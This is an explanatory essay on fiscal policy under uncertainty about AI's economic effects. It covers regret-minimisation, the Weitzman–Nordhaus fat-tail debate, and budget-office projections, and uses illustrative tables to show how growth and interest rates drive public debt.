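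Many economists therefore present scenarios but decline to say how likely each one is. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) do this for the US budget in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* because they find assigning probabilities "exceedingly difficult". This is honest, but a minister deciding how much to spend on insurance against the worst scenario still needs some idea of how likely it is. Readers may also assume that the middle scenario is the most likely, even if nobody chose it for that reason.

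Another rule is to minimise regret, the difference between how an option turns out and how the best option would have turned out. This rule doesn't require probabilities. Suppose a government is deciding whether to fund retraining and income support for workers who lose their jobs to AI. The invented figures below give the total cost to the country, including the harm to workers, as a percentage of one year's GDP.

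| Option | Few jobs lost | Some jobs lost | Many jobs lost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large programme now | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Small programme that can grow | 1 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Wait | 0 | 5 | 14 | 8 |

If many people lose their jobs, waiting costs 14 and the large programme costs 6, so the regret from waiting is 8. The small programme has the smallest worst-case regret, so a policymaker who wants to minimise that regret would choose it.

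But the rule ignores how likely each outcome is. If the chances of the three outcomes are 90%, 8% and 2%, waiting has the lowest average cost (0.7, against 1.3 for the small programme). Whoever chooses the scenarios can also largely determine the result. Suppose someone adds a case in which most jobs disappear, and the three options cost 20, 30 and 50. The large programme now has the smallest worst regret, however improbable the new case is.

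### Weitzman's fat tails and Nordhaus's reply

In a 2009 paper, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman made the best-known case for focusing on extreme outcomes. He argued that we have too little data on severe warming to rule out a fat-tailed probability distribution, in which the chance of an outcome falls slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

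His argument combines this with a common assumption that money is worth more to poorer people. In one standard version, a dollar becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves. Suppose each further halving is a tenth as likely as the one before. Then each step adds 4 × 1/10, or 0.4, times as much as the previous step to the expected value of an extra dollar in the future, and the total is finite. If each halving is instead half as likely as the one before, each step adds 4 × 1/2, or 2, times as much as the previous step, and the total is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that people today should give up almost everything to provide a little more for that future. Weitzman called it the "dismal theorem".

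Nordhaus replied the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*. He agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters, but showed that the result is infinite only if the tail is fat enough and the value of a dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The same reasoning would justify unlimited spending against any other remote catastrophe with a similar tail. People can also learn as the planet warms, and cut emissions faster if the news is bad.

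Nordhaus is right that the theorem can't determine how much a government should spend. Weitzman didn't take the infinity literally either. He put an upper limit on the loss, but the answer then depends on that limit, which nobody can measure. His more modest point, that a cost-benefit analysis may leave out most of what matters if it cuts off the extremes, still holds. Nordhaus's point about learning is weaker when the harm can't be undone, as with the loss of an ice sheet.

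The extreme outcomes of AI could help or harm public budgets. Very fast growth would make debts easier to pay, but AI could also remove many of the jobs whose wages governments tax.

### How budget offices and central banks treat AI

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that prepares budget forecasts for Congress, first included a productivity gain from AI in its baseline in February 2026. It assumes AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth in nonfarm business over the next decade. That sector is about three-quarters of the economy, so this directly adds about 0.075 points a year to GDP growth, almost the same as Acemoglu's estimate for TFP.

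*The Budget and Economic Outlook*, CBO's testimony to the Senate (Swagel 2026), projects that growth will average 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. It also projects that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP to 120% over the decade and reach 175% by 2056. Administration officials were more optimistic, forecasting growth of 3 to 4% for 2026, as Lawder and Cowan reported for Reuters.

CSIS reports a CBO rule of thumb that a lasting change of 0.1 percentage points in assumed productivity growth changes projected ten-year deficits by about $300 billion. CSIS calculates that if the recent pickup in productivity proves temporary, the government could have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over the decade. Anyone who extends the recent trend faces that risk, but CBO's own AI assumption accounts for only a small part of it.

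Dynan and colleagues add four scenarios to CBO's baseline. In the mildest, AI raises TFP growth in nonfarm business by a further 0.5 points a year, and everyone's income rises in proportion. Debt in 2056 is then about 136% of GDP, 39 points lower than in the baseline. In the harshest, TFP growth rises by one point, but employment falls by 6% and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population.

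About 30 points of the 39-point improvement come from assuming that federal spending will grow more slowly than the economy. Under current law, for example, benefits for people already retired rise with prices rather than wages. Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be partly illusory, because Congress has for decades kept most kinds of spending outside the largest benefit programmes roughly stable relative to GDP. If it did so again, much of the saving would disappear.

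The most optimistic official-sounding figure comes from a think tank. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings working paper, estimate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the yearly deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2% by 2036. But they think AI could also take back more than half of that gain:

- People may live longer and draw pensions and health benefits for more years.
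- Displaced workers may need income support.
- Income may shift from wages to capital, which the US taxes less.
- Interest rates may rise.
- An arms race in AI may increase defence spending.

The Budget Lab at Yale reached a similar conclusion by putting survey forecasts into a simple budget model. Debt levelled off as a share of GDP only in the most optimistic scenario, with strong growth and no mass unemployment, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026).

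Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has considered larger effects than CBO has. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reported that the OBR said AI could add up to 0.8 percentage points to productivity growth within ten years, but called the effect highly uncertain and expected most of it in the second half of the decade. The timing matters as much as the size, because a government that spent the expected revenue now would have to borrow until the growth arrived. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) stresses that any central forecast deserves little confidence, and the office publishes alternative scenarios alongside its central forecast.

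Central banks face a different timing problem. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, which could eventually hold down inflation. But so far, demand from data centres has pushed up the prices of goods such as memory chips enough to raise overall inflation. A central bank that cut interest rates now in anticipation of the productivity gains could make inflation worse if the gains came late. New estimates can also enter official use quickly, as happened when central banks built climate scenarios on a study that its authors later retracted.

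### What faster growth does to public debt

The effect of growth on debt follows from one line of arithmetic. With debt and deficits measured as percentages of GDP,

next year's debt = this year's debt × (1 + i) / (1 + g) + primary deficit

Here i is the average interest rate on the debt, g is nominal GDP growth (including inflation), and the primary deficit is the deficit before interest payments. Suppose debt is 100% of GDP, the interest rate is 3.5% and the primary deficit is 2% of GDP. These figures are close to CBO's for the United States. If nominal growth is 3.8%, debt after one year is 100 × 1.035/1.038 + 2, or 101.7% of GDP.

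The table shows debt after ten years for three growth rates. The slowest is roughly CBO's forecast, the middle one adds half a percentage point, and the fastest adds 2.2 points.

| Nominal growth | Interest rate stays at 3.5% | Interest rate rises by half of the extra growth | Interest rate rises by all of the extra growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 117 | 117 | 117 |
| 4.3% | 112 | 114 | 117 |
| 6% | 97 | 106 | 117 |

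If interest rates rise as much as growth does, the benefit disappears. The last column overstates how soon this would happen, because a government pays the new rate only on new borrowing and on old debt as it falls due. But it is realistic to expect higher rates. CBO expects them to rise by roughly as much as TFP growth, since faster growth usually makes people more willing to borrow and invest. Dynan and colleagues note that foreign investors could hold rates down, while demand for chips and power stations could push them up.

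The worst case is that investors expect a boom that never comes. If the interest rate rises to 4.5% and growth stays at 3.8%, debt reaches 128% of GDP.

Suppose the government is considering a permanent tax cut worth 1% of GDP and hopes AI will pay for it. The next table keeps the interest rate at 3.5% and ignores any effect of the policies on growth.

| Policy | Growth 3.8% | Growth 4.3% | Growth 6% |
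|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 117 | 112 | 97 |
| Tax cut now | 127 | 122 | 106 |
| Tax cut only after three years of fast growth | 117 | 112 | 103 |
| Primary deficit reduced to 0.3% of GDP | 100 | 95 | 81 |

The immediate tax cut leaves debt higher than it is today even if growth reaches 6%. Delaying the cut until after three years of fast growth avoids most of the risk, because the cut never takes effect in the two slower cases. The condition should use growth after inflation, or a burst of inflation could trigger the cut by mistake.

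A primary deficit of 0.3% of GDP keeps debt at or below today's level in all three cases, even if interest rates rise by as much as growth. But reaching that deficit would take spending cuts or tax rises of 1.7% of GDP, about $540 billion a year in the United States. These would hurt many people and could weaken the economy in the short run. In the failed boom, even that deficit would be too large, because holding debt steady would take a primary surplus of about 0.7% of GDP.

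Small measures are much easier to make safe. A trial retraining programme that costs 0.05% of GDP a year, about $16 billion in the United States, adds debt worth roughly 0.5% of GDP after ten years at any of these growth rates. A measure with a fixed end date is also fairly safe, if later governments let it end.

### Does caution mean doing nothing?

Few large policies will work in every plausible scenario, and opponents can always produce another model in which a given policy fails. Demanding such robustness can therefore become an excuse for waiting. In climate policy, for example, economists could have argued about the damage curve for another thirty years while emissions continued.

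But waiting has to be judged by the same test, and it did worst of the three options in the table of regrets. Dynan and colleagues give the example of the "China shock", the loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports, where much of the policy debate took place only after the damage had become entrenched. They add that if AI's gains go mainly to wealthy owners of capital, those owners may become powerful enough to block a later response.

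They suggest starting some policies small, so that a government can expand them quickly. One is help for displaced workers through a modernised Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade, which the US government began phasing out in 2022. Another is a public fund that buys modest amounts of company shares, so that the public gains if profits soar. A law could also set triggers in advance, for example to increase support if unemployment stays above a fixed level.

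This answers the objection for policies that are cheap or easy to reverse. It doesn't help much with expensive ones, such as a universal basic income of $15,000 a year, which Dynan and colleagues estimate would cost more than $5 trillion annually. To decide on a policy like that, a government has to judge, at least roughly, how likely mass job loss is.

Some critics worry more about models that encourage too much action. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *AI Economics Must Avoid The Ethical Mistakes Of Climate Economics* criticizes the growth framework behind both the social cost of carbon and a model of AI regulation that Acemoglu co-wrote. It is an opinion piece from an advocacy group that opposes most regulation, and it offers little evidence against that model. But Dynan and colleagues, who have no such agenda, also found that the framework gives no clear answer on whether AI justifies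 larger or smaller deficits.

### Six questions to ask about an estimate

**What does it measure?** Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that, according to the Brookings paper, AI could take $2.2 trillion off the US deficit by 2036. CSIS gives the same figure for the possible cost of misreading productivity data. The two figures are not comparable. CSIS's is a ten-year total, while the Brookings figure seems to be for 2036 alone, since it equals nearly 5% of that year's projected GDP.

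**How many years does it cover?** The Brookings model covers ten years, so it leaves out most of the growth in pension and health costs that takes debt to 175% of GDP by 2056.

Policymakers can check which input affects an estimate most. Harris and colleagues say GDP growth affects their result far more than anything else, so a reader who doubts the assumed boom should doubt the whole saving, however carefully the paper treats the five offsets.

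**Who has replicated it?** Nobody appears to have rerun the Brookings model yet. Dynan and colleagues also find that debt keeps rising despite faster growth, but they too use CBO's projections, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if the two studies had used separate baselines.

A funder's interest in a result is a reason to look first at the assumptions that favour the funder, though it doesn't make the result wrong. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which supported the Brookings paper, campaigns for lower federal debt and might welcome the finding that AI won't solve the debt problem. Companies that sell AI have the opposite interest.

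**What evidence would change it?** Soto and colleagues group the available indicators in the order in which they should move. AI gets better and cheaper, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and only then do productivity and employment change across the economy. Several of the later indicators were still weak in CSIS's analysis:

| Indicator | Recent reading | What would suggest a larger effect from AI |
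|---|---|---|
| Output and hours worked | Output growth has barely changed since 2013–19, while growth in labour input has slowed by 1.3 points a year | Output itself speeds up, as in 1995–2000, when it grew about 5% a year |
| TFP, adjusted for how hard firms work their staff and equipment | Up 0.07% in the year to early 2026 | Several years of clearly faster growth |
| Productivity by industry | None of six measures of AI exposure predicted which industries sped up by 2024 | Exposed industries pull ahead of their own earlier trends |

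CSIS thinks firms that kept too many workers during the pandemic have since been letting their workforces shrink, which raises output per hour without any new technology. Its industry data end in 2024, before AI agents came into wide use, so they provide little evidence about the latest systems.

When planning the budget, a finance ministry should also compare interest rates with growth and watch wages as a share of national income, because a fall in that share would reduce tax receipts even if GDP grew quickly. If the ministry writes down in advance which readings would make it raise or lower its forecast, ministers will find it harder to pick whichever number suits their plans.
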